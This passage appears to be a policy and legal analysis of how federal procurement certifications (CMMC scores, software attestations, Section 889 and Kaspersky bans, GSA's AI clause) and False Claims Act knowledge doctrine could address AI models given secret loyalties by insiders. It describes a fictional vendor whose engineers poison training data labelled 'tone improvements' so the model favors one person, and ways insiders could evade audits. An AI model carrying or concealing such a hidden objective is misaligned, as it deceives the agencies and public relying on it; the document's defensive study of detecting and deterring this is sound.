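MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had Army and Air Force contracts that required all the NIST controls. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP left the 104 on record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company.

The company admitted these facts when it settled for $4.6 million in March 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. It also admitted that it had used an outside email host without ensuring it met the required security standard, and that until January 2021 it had lacked the consolidated security plans its contracts required. Kevin Berich, the company's head of security, sued both the company and its chief executive as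 relator, according to Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. He received $851,000.

The scores are 246 points apart. No control is worth more than five points, so the scores must differ on at least 50 of the 110 controls, far more than an honest disagreement about a few unclear rules would explain. But MORSECORP did not admit that anyone there knew in January 2021 that the score was wrong. The consultant's finding made the company's knowledge much easier to prove from July 2022 onward. *For Better or MORSE* (Byers, Chao and colleagues, 2025) calls this the first FCA settlement based on a defense contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

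The consultant reported to MORSECORP, which could keep the result to itself. An accredited CMMC assessor must upload the final report to a government database, so the Defense Department would have learned of a score like −142 without a whistleblower. An AI program should copy this rule. If an auditor found signs that a model favored one person and told only the vendor, the vendor's managers could dispute the finding for months while continuing to bill the agency.

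### Why the Pentagon suspended outside assessments

Phase 1 of CMMC began on November 10, 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessments. Phase 2 was due on November 10, 2026. Under it, many contractors that handle controlled unclassified information would have needed an outside firm to examine their records, interview their employees and test their security before they could compete for contracts.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2, mainly because of its effect on small businesses. CSIS reports that the Pentagon had estimated the cost of a small company's initial outside assessment and affirmation at about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessment firm. The Small Business Administration put total costs as high as $594,000, but that figure includes security measures these contractors should have had since 2017. In the meantime, the Pentagon is relying on self-assessments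 and selected government assessments.

The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms, objected, telling the department that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". It has an interest in saying so, but the inspector general's review and MORSECORP's two scores support its view.

By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the program should rely less on assessments made at a single point in time. In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). As of early December, the department does not appear to have set a new date for Phase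 2.

### The attestation form for secure software

CMMC covers contractors' own computers. The government also tried attestations about how companies build the software they sell, which are closer to what a program for AI models would need.

That effort followed the SolarWinds breach, discovered in December 2020. Russian intelligence officers had added malicious code to an update of SolarWinds' network-management software, and the company unknowingly sent the update to thousands of customers, including federal agencies. As with a secret loyalty, the attackers had corrupted the product before the customer received it.

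President Biden ordered new software security rules in May 2021, and in September 2022 OMB told agencies to obtain attestations from software producers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released a common form for these attestations in March 2024. On the form, a company's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attested that the company built its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to maintain trusted supply chains for its code, kept records of where the code came from, and checked it for vulnerabilities. A company could submit an assessment by an approved outside firm instead.

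The form did not require anyone to attest that the software contained no malicious code. A company could have signed it truthfully and still shipped a corrupted update if the attackers had defeated controls the company was using.

In January 2026, OMB withdrew the government-wide requirement in memorandum M-26-05. It called the process unproven and burdensome, and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and may still use the form.

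OMB's position was reasonable, since there was little evidence that signing the form made software safer. But a common form gives every agency the same minimum standard and saves vendors from answering a different questionnaire for each customer. It also produces a dated statement by a named person, which is useful in a fraud case even if the form didn't prevent the fraud.

### Which parts of CMMC would transfer to AI

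CMMC itself would do little about a disloyal model. It covers a contractor's systems only if they handle government information or help protect systems that do, and it exempts contracts exclusively for commercial off-the-shelf products. A vendor could have a perfect score for its office network and still sell the government a model that serves someone else's interests.

CMMC's requirement for a named signer would be easy to copy. Its affirming official must be responsible for the company's compliance and have the authority to affirm it. At an AI company, the best choice might be whoever runs model training. That person would know the work and find it harder to plead ignorance than the vice-president in the fictional case, who signed a statement about engineering work they may never have seen. Signers might also face personal liability, which would give them a reason to ask questions before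 signing.

A scored checklist is also possible. The vendor could earn points for requiring two people to approve each change to the training data, keeping logs that its engineers can't edit, and signing every checkpoint. Some existing controls would also help, such as the Level 3 requirement that contractors use cryptographic signatures or similar methods to verify that essential software is intact.

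A high score would be hard to interpret. The NIST controls mainly block unauthorized access and protect sensitive information, so a company could have all 110 in place while three authorized engineers secretly trained a model to serve one person. CMMC's point values also rest on long experience of how intruders break into networks. Nobody has comparable experience with hidden loyalties, so the point values on an AI checklist would be guesses.

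Experiments could improve those guesses. A vendor could ask trusted staff to try to plant harmless loyalties in test copies of a model under different sets of controls, then count how many attempts succeeded under each set. If requiring a second approver stopped half of the attempts and signing checkpoints stopped none, the second-approver requirement should be worth more points.

Even a good checklist would go out of date, because auditing methods for AI change faster than CMMC updates its requirements. In May 2024, NIST replaced the version of SP 800-171 that CMMC uses, but the program had not adopted the replacement by March 2026, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Once the rules change, updating the assessors' training and exams could take up to another year. An insider could also learn exactly what to evade from a fixed public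 list of tests, so assessors should be free to choose some of the tests themselves.

### Finding independent assessors

The CMMC rule bars people from taking part in a company's assessment if they have advised the company on CMMC preparation in the past three years. Assessors must also pass background checks, and their firms must undergo a review for foreign ownership or influence. But contractors pay the firms that assess them, so a firm that wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient.

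Independent assessors would be harder to find for AI than for cybersecurity. Many of the people who know how to look for hidden objectives work for AI developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access to models. An agency could choose and pay the auditor itself, or use government assessors, as CMMC does at Level 3. It should also be able to order a second assessment. Under CMMC, if government assessors find that a contractor doesn't comply, their finding overrides the contractor's existing status.

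Auditors would need strong security of their own because they would handle the model's weights. A CMMC assessment firm must pass a government assessment against the Level 2 controls, and its assessors may not keep assessment data on personal devices. A firm that held a frontier model's weights would be a much more attractive target than one that held reports on contractors' computer systems.

The supply of assessors is another problem. GAO found that in December 2025, about five years after the program was established, there were 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. Only 290 of the assessors were qualified to lead a team, and each team needs a leader, so at most 290 assessments could run at a time. The defense industry has about 200,000 companies, although many would never need an outside assessment. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance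 Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that experts thought the program needed thousands of assessors.

An AI program would need fewer assessments than CMMC because few companies train frontier models from scratch, and those companies could afford assessments more easily than a small machine shop could. Firms that adapt models for agencies would also need to be assessed, since their engineers could plant a hidden loyalty in a model too. But each assessment would take much rarer skills. A competent security professional can check whether a network requires two-factor login, while searching a model's weights for a hidden objective is still a research problem.

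AI agents could do some of this work, as the automated investigator did in *AuditBench*. The agency would then have to trust the auditing model as well. If the vendor supplied the auditing model, the same engineers might have corrupted both it and the model being audited.

A shortage of assessors also creates pressure to waive assessments. Defense officials told GAO that they could manage such problems with waivers, and GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program. An agency that wanted the newest model immediately would have a strong reason to waive the assessment.

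### How often a vendor should sign again

A CMMC assessment is valid for three years. A vendor that released a new version of its model every two weeks would release 78 versions in that time. If a full audit took 300 hours, auditing every version would take 23,400 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work for one person. A yearly affirmation would take much less work, but it could describe a version that the agency had stopped using months earlier.

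Renewing different statements at different times would be more practical. The vendor could describe its access rules and logging once a year. With each release, it would sign a short record giving the model's checksum, the data it had added, any change to the model's standing instructions, and who approved the release. Software could prepare most of this record. Auditors would fully examine every new base model and a random selection of later versions.

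The agency shouldn't exempt updates that the vendor calls minor, because an insider would choose that label. In the fictional case, the engineers' "tone improvements" would probably qualify for such an exemption.

Suppose the fictional vendor released one version with each of its 24 monthly invoices, and each version had a one-in-ten chance of a full audit. The chance of at least one audit would be 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. An insider who needed the model's disloyalty to persist from version to version could not count on avoiding an audit, although the auditors might miss the disloyalty. The chance of an audit before any particular invoice would be much lower, so the agency might use a disloyal model for months before anyone examined it.

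### A possible AI affirmation

The table sketches an affirmation that the fictional vendor's head of training could sign with each monthly invoice. The affirmation uses only the grades of attestation that a vendor can support, and it does not claim that the model has no hidden loyalty.

| Subject | Sample statement | What investigators could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "The checksum in Annex A identifies the model we delivered on August 1." | The agency's copy or the running system |
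| Access | "Since March 1, only the 14 people in Annex B could change the training data or weights. Annex B lists every exception to our access rules and who approved it." | Access records |
| Data | "Annex C lists every dataset we used, who added it and who approved it." | Training logs and checkpoints |
| Audit | "Annex D identifies the last version that outside auditors examined and what they could access. They sent their full report directly to the agency." | The auditors' report |
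| Open problems | "Annex E lists every sign of a hidden objective that our staff or auditors reported and we have not explained." | Internal messages |
| Inquiry | "In the past 30 days I asked all 14 people whether they knew of a hidden objective. Their signed answers are attached." | The answers and later interviews |
| Corrections | "We have learned of nothing that made an earlier affirmation false, except what we list in Annex F." | Emails, audit reports and earlier affirmations |

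The statement about corrections is meant for a company in MORSECORP's position. If the fictional vendor's managers learned of the loyalty after the tenth invoice and told the signer, the signer would have to disclose it or sign as many as 14 false statements. The government would then no longer have to rely on what the invoices left out, if someone could show what the signer knew.

The list of open problems would work like CMMC's plans for fixing gaps, but the agency should not allow 180 days for every problem. An unexplained drop in accuracy on one test might wait, but evidence that the model favors a particular person should stop delivery until someone has explained it.

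The vendor would probably want to add that no available test can rule out a hidden loyalty. This caveat is true and would keep the agency from reading too much into the affirmation, but the vendor might later cite it to argue that the agency had knowingly accepted the risk. The contract could address that argument by stating that the agency accepts the limits of the tests but not any loyalty the vendor knows about.

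Requiring the signature would also take legal authority, because GSA can't add a certification requirement on its own. Congress used the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act to order the Defense Department to create the framework behind CMMC, and it could order a similar framework for AI.

If the head of training had ordered the loyalty, they could sign every statement without hesitation and supply false annexes. The agency would then depend on evidence that the signer did not control, so the auditors should send their report directly to the agency, and the 14 employees should be able to send their answers directly too.

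## What do the Huawei, ZTE and Kaspersky certifications show?

A vendor can usually certify who made a product, because purchase orders, license agreements and parts lists record it. Two federal bans rely on this, one covering the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the other covering Huawei, ZTE and three more Chinese makers of telecommunications and surveillance equipment. Similar rules for AI models could help keep a distrusted foreign developer's model out of an agency, but they would not reveal what a few engineers at an American company had done to its model.

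### What the two laws ban

Section 1634 of the 2018 defense authorization act bars agencies from using anything that Kaspersky developed or provided, "in whole or in part". It took effect on October 1, 2018, after reports linked the company to the Kremlin and Russian intelligence, according to McCarter & English's *The FAR Takes Aim at Russia's Kaspersky Lab*. The ban extends to Kaspersky's successors, to companies that control it or share its owner, and to those in which it holds a majority stake. The FAR Council writes the main federal purchasing rules, and the definitions in its model text, *Part 40* (2026), also cover components, so an American company's firewall would be banned if it contained a virus scanner that Kaspersky had partly written.

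Section 889 of the 2019 act names five Chinese companies. The contract clause that applies it, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), covers all telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but covers equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua only for purposes such as public safety and the security of government buildings. The clause also covers equipment from any company that the Secretary of Defense reasonably believes is connected to the Chinese government.

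Part A of section 889, in force since August 2019, covers what a contractor sells to the government. Part B, in force since August 2020, covers what the contractor itself uses, even in work unrelated to a federal contract. A company that sells accounting software to an agency could therefore lose its eligibility because of a Huawei router in its own warehouse. Both parts apply only if the banned equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of a system or a critical technology in it. There are exceptions for services such as roaming and for equipment that can neither redirect nor read users' data.

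### What a vendor certifies

Under Part A, every bidder states before the award whether it will provide banned equipment, according to the interim rule in the Federal Register (2020). Under Part B, the bidder states whether it uses such equipment itself. A later rule, the Federal Register's *Prohibition on Contracting With Entities Using Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services* (2020), lets bidders make the Part B statement once a year in the government's contractor database.

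The difference in tense could matter in an FCA case, because "We do not use Huawei equipment" states a present fact, while "We will not provide Huawei equipment" sounds like the kind of promise that falls outside the Act under *Lynn*. A plaintiff could reply that a bidder offering a finished product is describing what that product already contains.

Before making the Part B statement, the vendor must conduct a "reasonable inquiry", which the clause defines as one designed to uncover "any information in the entity's possession" about who made or provided the equipment the vendor uses. The inquiry doesn't have to include an internal or outside audit. The vendor would probably search its purchase records and ask whoever runs its network, but it wouldn't have to open the routers. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Part A statement currently requires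 no such inquiry.

This standard protects a vendor whose supplier lied to it. If the vendor's invoices list an American manufacturer and no one at the vendor has reason to doubt them, its statement may be false, but the vendor probably lacks scienter. A vendor that never checked an invoice listing Dahua would have trouble calling its statement an honest mistake.

A contractor that discovers banned equipment in a system while performing the contract must report it within one business day. The report must include the supplier, brand, model number and any readily available information about what the contractor is doing to fix the problem. Within another ten business days, the contractor must describe its earlier efforts to keep such equipment out and the further steps it will take. These deadlines are workable because equipment with a brand and model number is easy to identify. An AI vendor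 that found signs of a hidden loyalty might need weeks to work out what it had found, so an equivalent rule would have to require the vendor to report its suspicion before confirming it.

The contractor must include the Part A ban, but not the Part B ban, in its subcontracts. A subcontractor may therefore use Huawei equipment in its own offices if it doesn't supply that equipment to the government.

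### How the purchasing rules changed in 2025 and 2026

These bans used to be in separate subparts of part 4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), each with its own contract clause. In 2025 the FAR Council published model text that moved them into part 40 with other supply-chain bans, and agencies began using that text through class deviations. Defense contracts also follow a companion part 240. DARS, the office in charge of the Pentagon's purchasing rules, added a section called "Prohibited Sources" to that part.

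On June 23, 2026, the FAR Council proposed to make the reorganization permanent and change some of the rules. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026) describes a combined provision for bidders' statements and a combined clause for contractors. Both would require a reasonable inquiry for every ban they contain, including Part A of section 889. Vendors would have 72 hours to report a problem instead of one business day.

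Under the proposal, submitting an offer would also represent that the bidder complies with section 889 and several other bans, unless the bidder attached a disclosure. This would help an FCA plaintiff prove that a false statement exists, because every offer without a disclosure would contain a present-tense statement of compliance. But it could make scienter harder to prove, because a sales manager might upload an offer without ever thinking about Huawei, whereas someone who must answer a direct question has at least read it.

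A certification that a company makes automatically by submitting an offer would be a poor model for dealing with hidden loyalties. If the company in the fictional case certified its three engineers' honesty this way, they would never have to sign a lie themselves.

Under another proposed change, equipment would count as "produced" by Huawei if Huawei had manufactured, designed or developed it, or licensed the intellectual property in it. A camera that Hikvision designed would count as produced by Hikvision even if another company assembled it and sold it under an American brand.

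### Costs, waivers and relabeled equipment

Even a certification about simple facts can be expensive. When officials issued the Part B rule in 2020, they estimated it would cost contractors more than $10 billion in the first year. Contractors had to check equipment throughout their businesses, including equipment bought long before the ban. An AI company would have far fewer base models to trace than a large manufacturer has routers and cameras, but it might also have to trace millions of training documents.

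The government has also needed exceptions. The Director of National Intelligence gave the Defense Department a temporary waiver from Part B in August 2020, as the ban took effect. Under the FAR Council's model text, a waiver can cover only some of the products in a purchase. The contracting officer must either choose a bidder that doesn't need a waiver or wait for written approval before awarding the contract.

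Relabeling is the obvious way to cheat. In November 2019, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Aventura Technologies, a surveillance company on Long Island, and several of its employees with selling Chinese-made equipment as American-made. Its customers included the armed forces, and prosecutors said that some of the equipment had known security flaws. The charges concerned false claims of American origin, not a section 889 certification, but they show how investigators can prove such a lie, because the equipment came from a factory and left shipping records when it crossed a border.

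An honest reseller further down the supply chain may not have those records, and the inquiry standard doesn't require it to look for them. If Aventura's equipment had passed through such a reseller, the reseller's certification would have been false but probably not knowingly so. A plaintiff would have to pursue the company that changed the labels, on the theory that it had caused the false claim. A relator from that company would be especially useful, since an agency can't tell from its own paperwork that a supplier lied.

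### Bans on foreign AI models

Lawmakers have begun to apply the same method to AI. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to remove AI built by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems. Several states, including Texas and New York, had already banned DeepSeek from government devices. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would create a list of AI from companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and generally bar agencies from using anything on it.

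A ban on listed companies is harder to enforce for AI models than for routers. Anyone can copy and rename an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its weights, and no factory or customs record would reveal the copy.

In its March 2026 draft, GSA tried to avoid naming companies by requiring "American AI Systems", which it defined as systems developed and produced in the United States. The draft also banned AI components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. Baker Botts described a typical system that would be hard to classify, in which an American company builds the model, but workers in Kenya label the data, research labs around the world supply open-source components, and a factory in Taiwan makes the chips.

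The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* objected that contractors have little or no ability to verify where open-source models were developed. It said a deadline of 30 days after a contract award was "operationally impossible" for certifying complex systems. It suggested asking who controls the model and where its weights are hosted, instead of tracing every component.

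GSA softened the ban in June. Contractors would have had to "maximize" their use of models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate, free of foreign control, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). They could have used incidental foreign components, such as published research, if these created no security or foreign-control risk. This was easier to comply with but much harder to enforce through the FCA, because a plaintiff would find it harder to prove that a company failed to "maximize" its use of such models than to prove that a component is foreign.

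Companies still worried that the rule would exclude open-weight models. Nvidia argued that a publisher with no relationship to the government couldn't meet the obligations (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, objected to taking responsibility for models it doesn't control. The trade group ACT asked GSA to exempt developers who publish open models but don't host them.

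GSA's final clause, issued in the fall, partly addressed this objection by requiring contractors to pass its terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data. It also defined a "Fully Open Model" as one whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all public, and an "Open-Weight Model" as one whose weights are public but whose corresponding code and data are not. Contractors don't have to pass down the terms on origin, ownership and foreign control for fully open models, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models, Will reported.

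It makes sense to treat the two groups differently because outsiders who can read all of a model's training data depend less on knowing who built it. Lamerton and Roger's data-screening results suggest that such access can help. But few developers publish all their data, so the exception will probably apply to few models. The publisher of an open-weight model may never handle government data, so the lack of an exception may matter less to the publisher than to the contractor that uses the model.

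### A US product built on foreign weights

Suppose a company in Virginia downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese lab. The company trains the model further on its own data, runs it on its own servers and sells it to an agency as an American product. The table applies five tests to this product. The first two assume that Congress has banned the lab as it banned Kaspersky or Huawei.

| Test | Does the product pass? | Reason |
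|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky ban: no part developed by the banned company | No | The lab developed the original weights |
| Section 889: no substantial or essential component from the banned company | Almost certainly not | The product would not work without those weights |
| GSA's March draft: no AI components from non-US entities | No | The lab is a non-US entity |
| GSA's June draft: maximize use of US-developed, managed and operated models | Unclear | A US company manages and operates the model, but a foreign lab did much of the development |
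| Coalition's proposal: who controls and hosts the model | Probably | The Virginia company does both |

The tests give different results because they address different dangers. The Coalition's test would stop a foreign company from reading an agency's prompts or changing the model after delivery, but it would do nothing about a loyalty that the lab had trained into the weights before publishing them. The Kaspersky test would exclude the product whether or not it had such a loyalty.

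If the Virginia company falsely certified that it had built the model itself, the lie would be fairly easy to prove. Further training often changes a model's weights only slightly, so an investigator could compare the product's weights with those of the published original. The agency probably couldn't do this before buying, because OMB advised against demanding weights, but the Justice Department could seek the weights in an investigation. Investigators could also use download logs and internal messages to show who knew the certification was false.

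A harder case would be a company that trained its own model from scratch on two million answers generated by the Chinese model. The product would contain none of the lab's weights, so a comparison of weights would find no copy. Whether the lab had "developed" part of the product would depend on whether training data counts as a component. A rule for AI models should specify whether it does, or honest vendors will give different answers.

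### A trusted company with disloyal engineers

The vendor in the fictional case would pass all five tests if it had built its model in the United States without foreign components. It could truthfully certify that no banned company had contributed to the model. The three engineers could sign the certification themselves, because it would concern the company's suppliers, none of whom did anything wrong.

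Bans based on origin still address part of the problem. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers, and a government may be able to pressure a developer in its own country. An agency can decide to avoid that risk without proving that a particular model is disloyal. But a company's country of incorporation is little help in identifying an executive who wants power at home.

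Will reported that more than 230 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, warned in a July 2026 letter that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", because such models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Many of these companies profit from open models, but their point applies to the fictional vendor, because its customers can't examine the weights and must rely on the company that employs the three engineers.

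The government's definitions are broader than its bans. The FAR Council's text defines supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or maliciously add unwanted functions to it, which would cover an American engineer who gives a model a secret loyalty. GSA came closer to the three engineers' case in June, when it asked whether its draft dealt with changes to a model that "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" while the contracting company stayed the same. But GSA asked only about foreign ownership or control.

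Extending the reasonable-inquiry standard to hidden loyalties would not be enough. The poisoned examples in the fictional case are on the vendor's servers, so they are information in its possession. But an inquiry that excludes audits would probably stop at the list of datasets, where the dataset is labeled "tone improvements". A vendor can usually find out who made a router by reading an invoice, but to find out what a dataset taught a model, it has to examine the data and test the model, which is the kind of work the standard lets vendors skip.

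A certification of origin could still help investigators if it identified the exact model the vendor had started from. If the Virginia company's engineers planted a loyalty during further training, investigators could download a clean copy of the Chinese lab's original and look for what had changed. The fictional vendor built its model entirely in-house, so its own engineers may have been able to alter any starting copy that investigators would use for comparison.

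## When does a company know what a rogue employee did to its model?

To decide whether a company knew something, a court has to decide which employees' knowledge counts as the company's. In the fictional case, the three engineers know about the loyalty but the vice-president who signed the attestation doesn't. Appeals courts disagree about whether a company in that position has knowingly made a false statement. The vendor could well escape FCA liability if the engineers kept their secret from everyone else. It would be much more likely to be held liable if a manager had received a clear warning and done nothing.

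### What the defendant believed

The leading case on scienter concerns SuperValu and Safeway, which ran retail pharmacies. Medicare and Medicaid often capped payment for a drug at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The relators alleged that both companies reported their full retail prices even though many customers paid much less. Safeway allegedly charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug, but reported prices as high as $108. Both companies had received a notice in 2006 that discounted prices counted as usual and customary prices, and SuperValu executives had described their discount program in emails as a "stealthy approach."

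The Seventh Circuit ruled for the companies because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" as meaning retail prices. It considered the companies' own beliefs irrelevant. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a unanimous Supreme Court rejected that approach and held that scienter depends on what the defendant knew and believed when it submitted the claim, so an interpretation its lawyers think of later is no defense. Four days after the decision, the United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023) cited it against the insurer Cigna, which had argued that the rules in its case were ambiguous.

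The Court also explained the three states of mind that the FCA covers.

| State of mind | What it means | Example at the fictional vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The defendant is aware that the claim is false | A manager has read the engineers' messages about the loyalty |
| Deliberate ignorance | The defendant is aware of a substantial risk of falsity and intentionally avoids checking | A manager hears about a suspicious dataset and tells staff not to open it |
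| Reckless disregard | The defendant is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of falsity and submits the claim anyway | A manager knows that nobody has resolved a serious warning and approves the invoice |

The phrase "unauthorized modifications" in the vice-president's attestation is also unclear. It might mean only changes by outsiders, or it might include changes by engineers who had permission to train the model but not to make it serve one person. If the vice-president sincerely meant the narrower reading when signing, the vendor might have a defense. An agency could prevent that defense by explaining the phrase in writing beforehand. The Court made a similar point about a sign that says "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". A driver can't rely on the sign's vagueness if a police officer has already told them that anything over 50 mph is unreasonable.

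In some areas of civil law, a person is reckless if a risk was so obvious that they should have known about it, even if they didn't. The Court said in a footnote that it was not deciding whether this standard applies to the FCA. The answer could matter a great deal to an AI company whose managers never considered that an employee might corrupt a model. *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026) includes scienter among the areas of FCA law where important questions remain.

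### Employees who work for the company and against it

*SuperValu* didn't settle whose beliefs count as a company's, because much of the evidence came from executives. Courts usually start with the agency-law rule that an employee's knowledge counts as the company's if the employee was acting within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

A company can be liable for a false statement if one employee knows it is false, even if the employee who signs it does not. In *Grand Union v. United States* (1983), cashiers at a grocery store allegedly helped customers defraud the food stamp program, while the head cashier who submitted the claims knew nothing about it. The Eleventh Circuit held that the company could be liable. In *US ex rel. Edwin P. Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Company* (2003), the company had falsely certified that a subcontract involved no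 conflict of interest. The Fourth Circuit found it sufficient that one employee knew the facts that made the certification false, though there was no evidence that this employee knew a certification was required or had been submitted, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fourth Circuit Interprets Corporate Knowledge And Materiality Under FCA* (2004). The company owed $195,000 in penalties for 26 invoices.

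These cases help a plaintiff in the fictional case, because the engineers may never have seen the attestation. But the cashiers and the Westinghouse employee weren't secretly sabotaging their employer's product. Agency law has an adverse-interest exception for an employee who acts entirely against the employer, because such an employee has every reason to hide the truth and it would be unrealistic to treat the employer as knowing it.

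Appeals courts differ on how much the employee's motive matters under the FCA. In *United States v. Ridglea State Bank* (1966), the Fifth Circuit refused to hold a bank liable for the acts of an employee who had not been trying to benefit it. In *United States v. O'Connell* (1989), the First Circuit held that a company could be liable for someone who acted with apparent authority, even if the company gained nothing. A person has apparent authority when the company has led outsiders to believe that the person speaks for it.

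A case under a related law, the Anti-Kickback Act, shows that the motive rule can be contested even within the Fifth Circuit. A trial judge dismissed a claim against the contractor KBR, partly because the government had not sufficiently alleged that the employees acted for KBR's benefit. The Fifth Circuit (2013) reversed and focused on whether the employees had enough authority for their knowledge to count as KBR's.

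The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that judges often consult, also limits the adverse-interest exception. An employer generally can't use the exception against an outsider who dealt with the employer in good faith, which would include a government agency that bought the model without knowing about the loyalty. Making the vendor bear an ordinary loss seems fair, since it hired and supervised the engineers, but making it pay triple damages is less obviously fair.

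An employee's rank may matter too. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm that defends companies, argues that most courts require evidence of a company-wide practice or an order from company leaders to hold a company liable for an alleged company-wide scheme. It thinks a junior employee's knowledge would rarely be enough, especially if the employee had no part in submitting the claims. A vendor could make this argument about the engineers. But one engineer can change a model that the vendor then delivers to every customer, so rank is a weaker guide to an engineer's influence than to a billing clerk's.

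### Adding up what different employees know

Suppose a data engineer at the vendor saw an odd dataset, a tester noticed that the model often praised one politician, and the vice-president knew about the attestation, but nobody knew all three facts. Under the theory of collective knowledge, a court could combine these facts and treat the company as knowing that the attestation was false.

In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*, Judge Tatel (2010) rejected that theory for the D.C. Circuit. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials. It certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but was also working for companies with a stake in such recycling. The trial judge told the jury to treat the knowledge of all of SAIC's employees "as if it was added together", and the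 jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted 60 false claims.

The D.C. Circuit vacated the FCA judgment, which made up nearly all of a $6.5 million award, and ordered a new trial. It reasoned that the instruction could turn a failure of communication into fraud, because a jury could find SAIC liable even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court objected to "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge", a phrase it borrowed from *Harrison*.

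The government had relied on *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which the First Circuit approved a similar instruction in a criminal case. The First Circuit worried that companies could avoid liability by dividing information among many employees. Tatel answered that Congress had addressed this problem in 1986, when it added deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard to the FCA. A Senate report had criticized the "ostrich-like" conduct of executives who insulate themselves from subordinates' false claims. If a company's structure prevented it from learning the truth, a plaintiff can use that as evidence of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, but must still prove one or the other.

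The D.C. Circuit's rule would not automatically protect the fictional vendor, because the engineers knew exactly what they had done. A plaintiff would not need to combine facts that different employees innocently knew. However, if the plaintiff relied on implied certification, the D.C. Circuit would also require proof that the company knew the requirement was material to payment. Engineers who had never read the contract might not know that.

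The Fifth Circuit (2015) went further toward holding companies liable in a Hurricane Katrina case. State Farm handled flood claims for a federal insurance program, while wind damage could fall under its own policies. A jury found that it had knowingly submitted a false $250,000 flood claim for a house that wind had destroyed. State Farm argued that its adjusters on the claim had acted in good faith. The court replied that this defense would let a company escape liability when managers devised a fraud and left "unsuspecting subordinates" to carry it out. It added that even if one person had to have the required state of mind, the jury could have found that a particular manager did.

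State Farm, in its *Supplemental Brief for Petitioner* (2016), described this as combining one group's bad intent with another employee's honest decision. It asked the Supreme Court to resolve an alleged conflict with the D.C. and Fourth Circuits. The Court agreed to decide only a separate question about the seal on qui tam complaints, which left the disagreement over corporate knowledge unresolved. State Farm may have exaggerated that disagreement, since the Fifth Circuit's alternative reasoning depends on one manager and doesn't require combining different employees' states of mind.

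### Four versions of the fictional case

If the engineers hide the loyalty from everyone, scienter is doubtful and may depend on where the relator sues. *Harrison* supports the relator because the engineers knew the facts and training the model was their job. The relator could also argue that the engineers acted partly for the vendor, because the same training runs improved the product. The vendor would reply that the engineers had betrayed it, and *Ridglea* would give the vendor a strong defense in the Fifth Circuit. *O'Connell* might help the relator less than it seems to, because the agency never dealt with the engineers. It would apply more naturally if an engineer had signed a statement that went to the agency.

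In another version, a tester reports after the fifth invoice that the model favors one person and that the behavior appeared after the "tone improvements" data was added. The manager replies that there is no time to investigate before the next release. The vendor likely has scienter for the remaining 19 invoices, worth $47.5 million, through deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The adverse-interest exception wouldn't help, because the manager was trying to protect the vendor's release schedule.

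The main defense would be that the manager honestly believed the behavior was an accident of training. After *SuperValu*, that belief matters even if it was unreasonable, although a jury may doubt that the manager held it. *Collective Corporate Knowledge and the Federal False Claims Act* (Halabi 2016) distinguishes structural from cognitive barriers to the flow of information inside firms. A manager who can't imagine that trusted colleagues would corrupt a model faces a cognitive barrier, but a manager who receives a specific report and refuses to read it has a much weaker excuse.

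In the third version, there is no warning, but the vendor also has no access logs and nobody reviews changes to the training data. If the vice-president knew this and signed anyway, scienter is likely based on reckless disregard. This follows from the torts Restatement's rule against implying that you have a basis for a statement when you know you don't. The Court relied on the same section in *SuperValu*.

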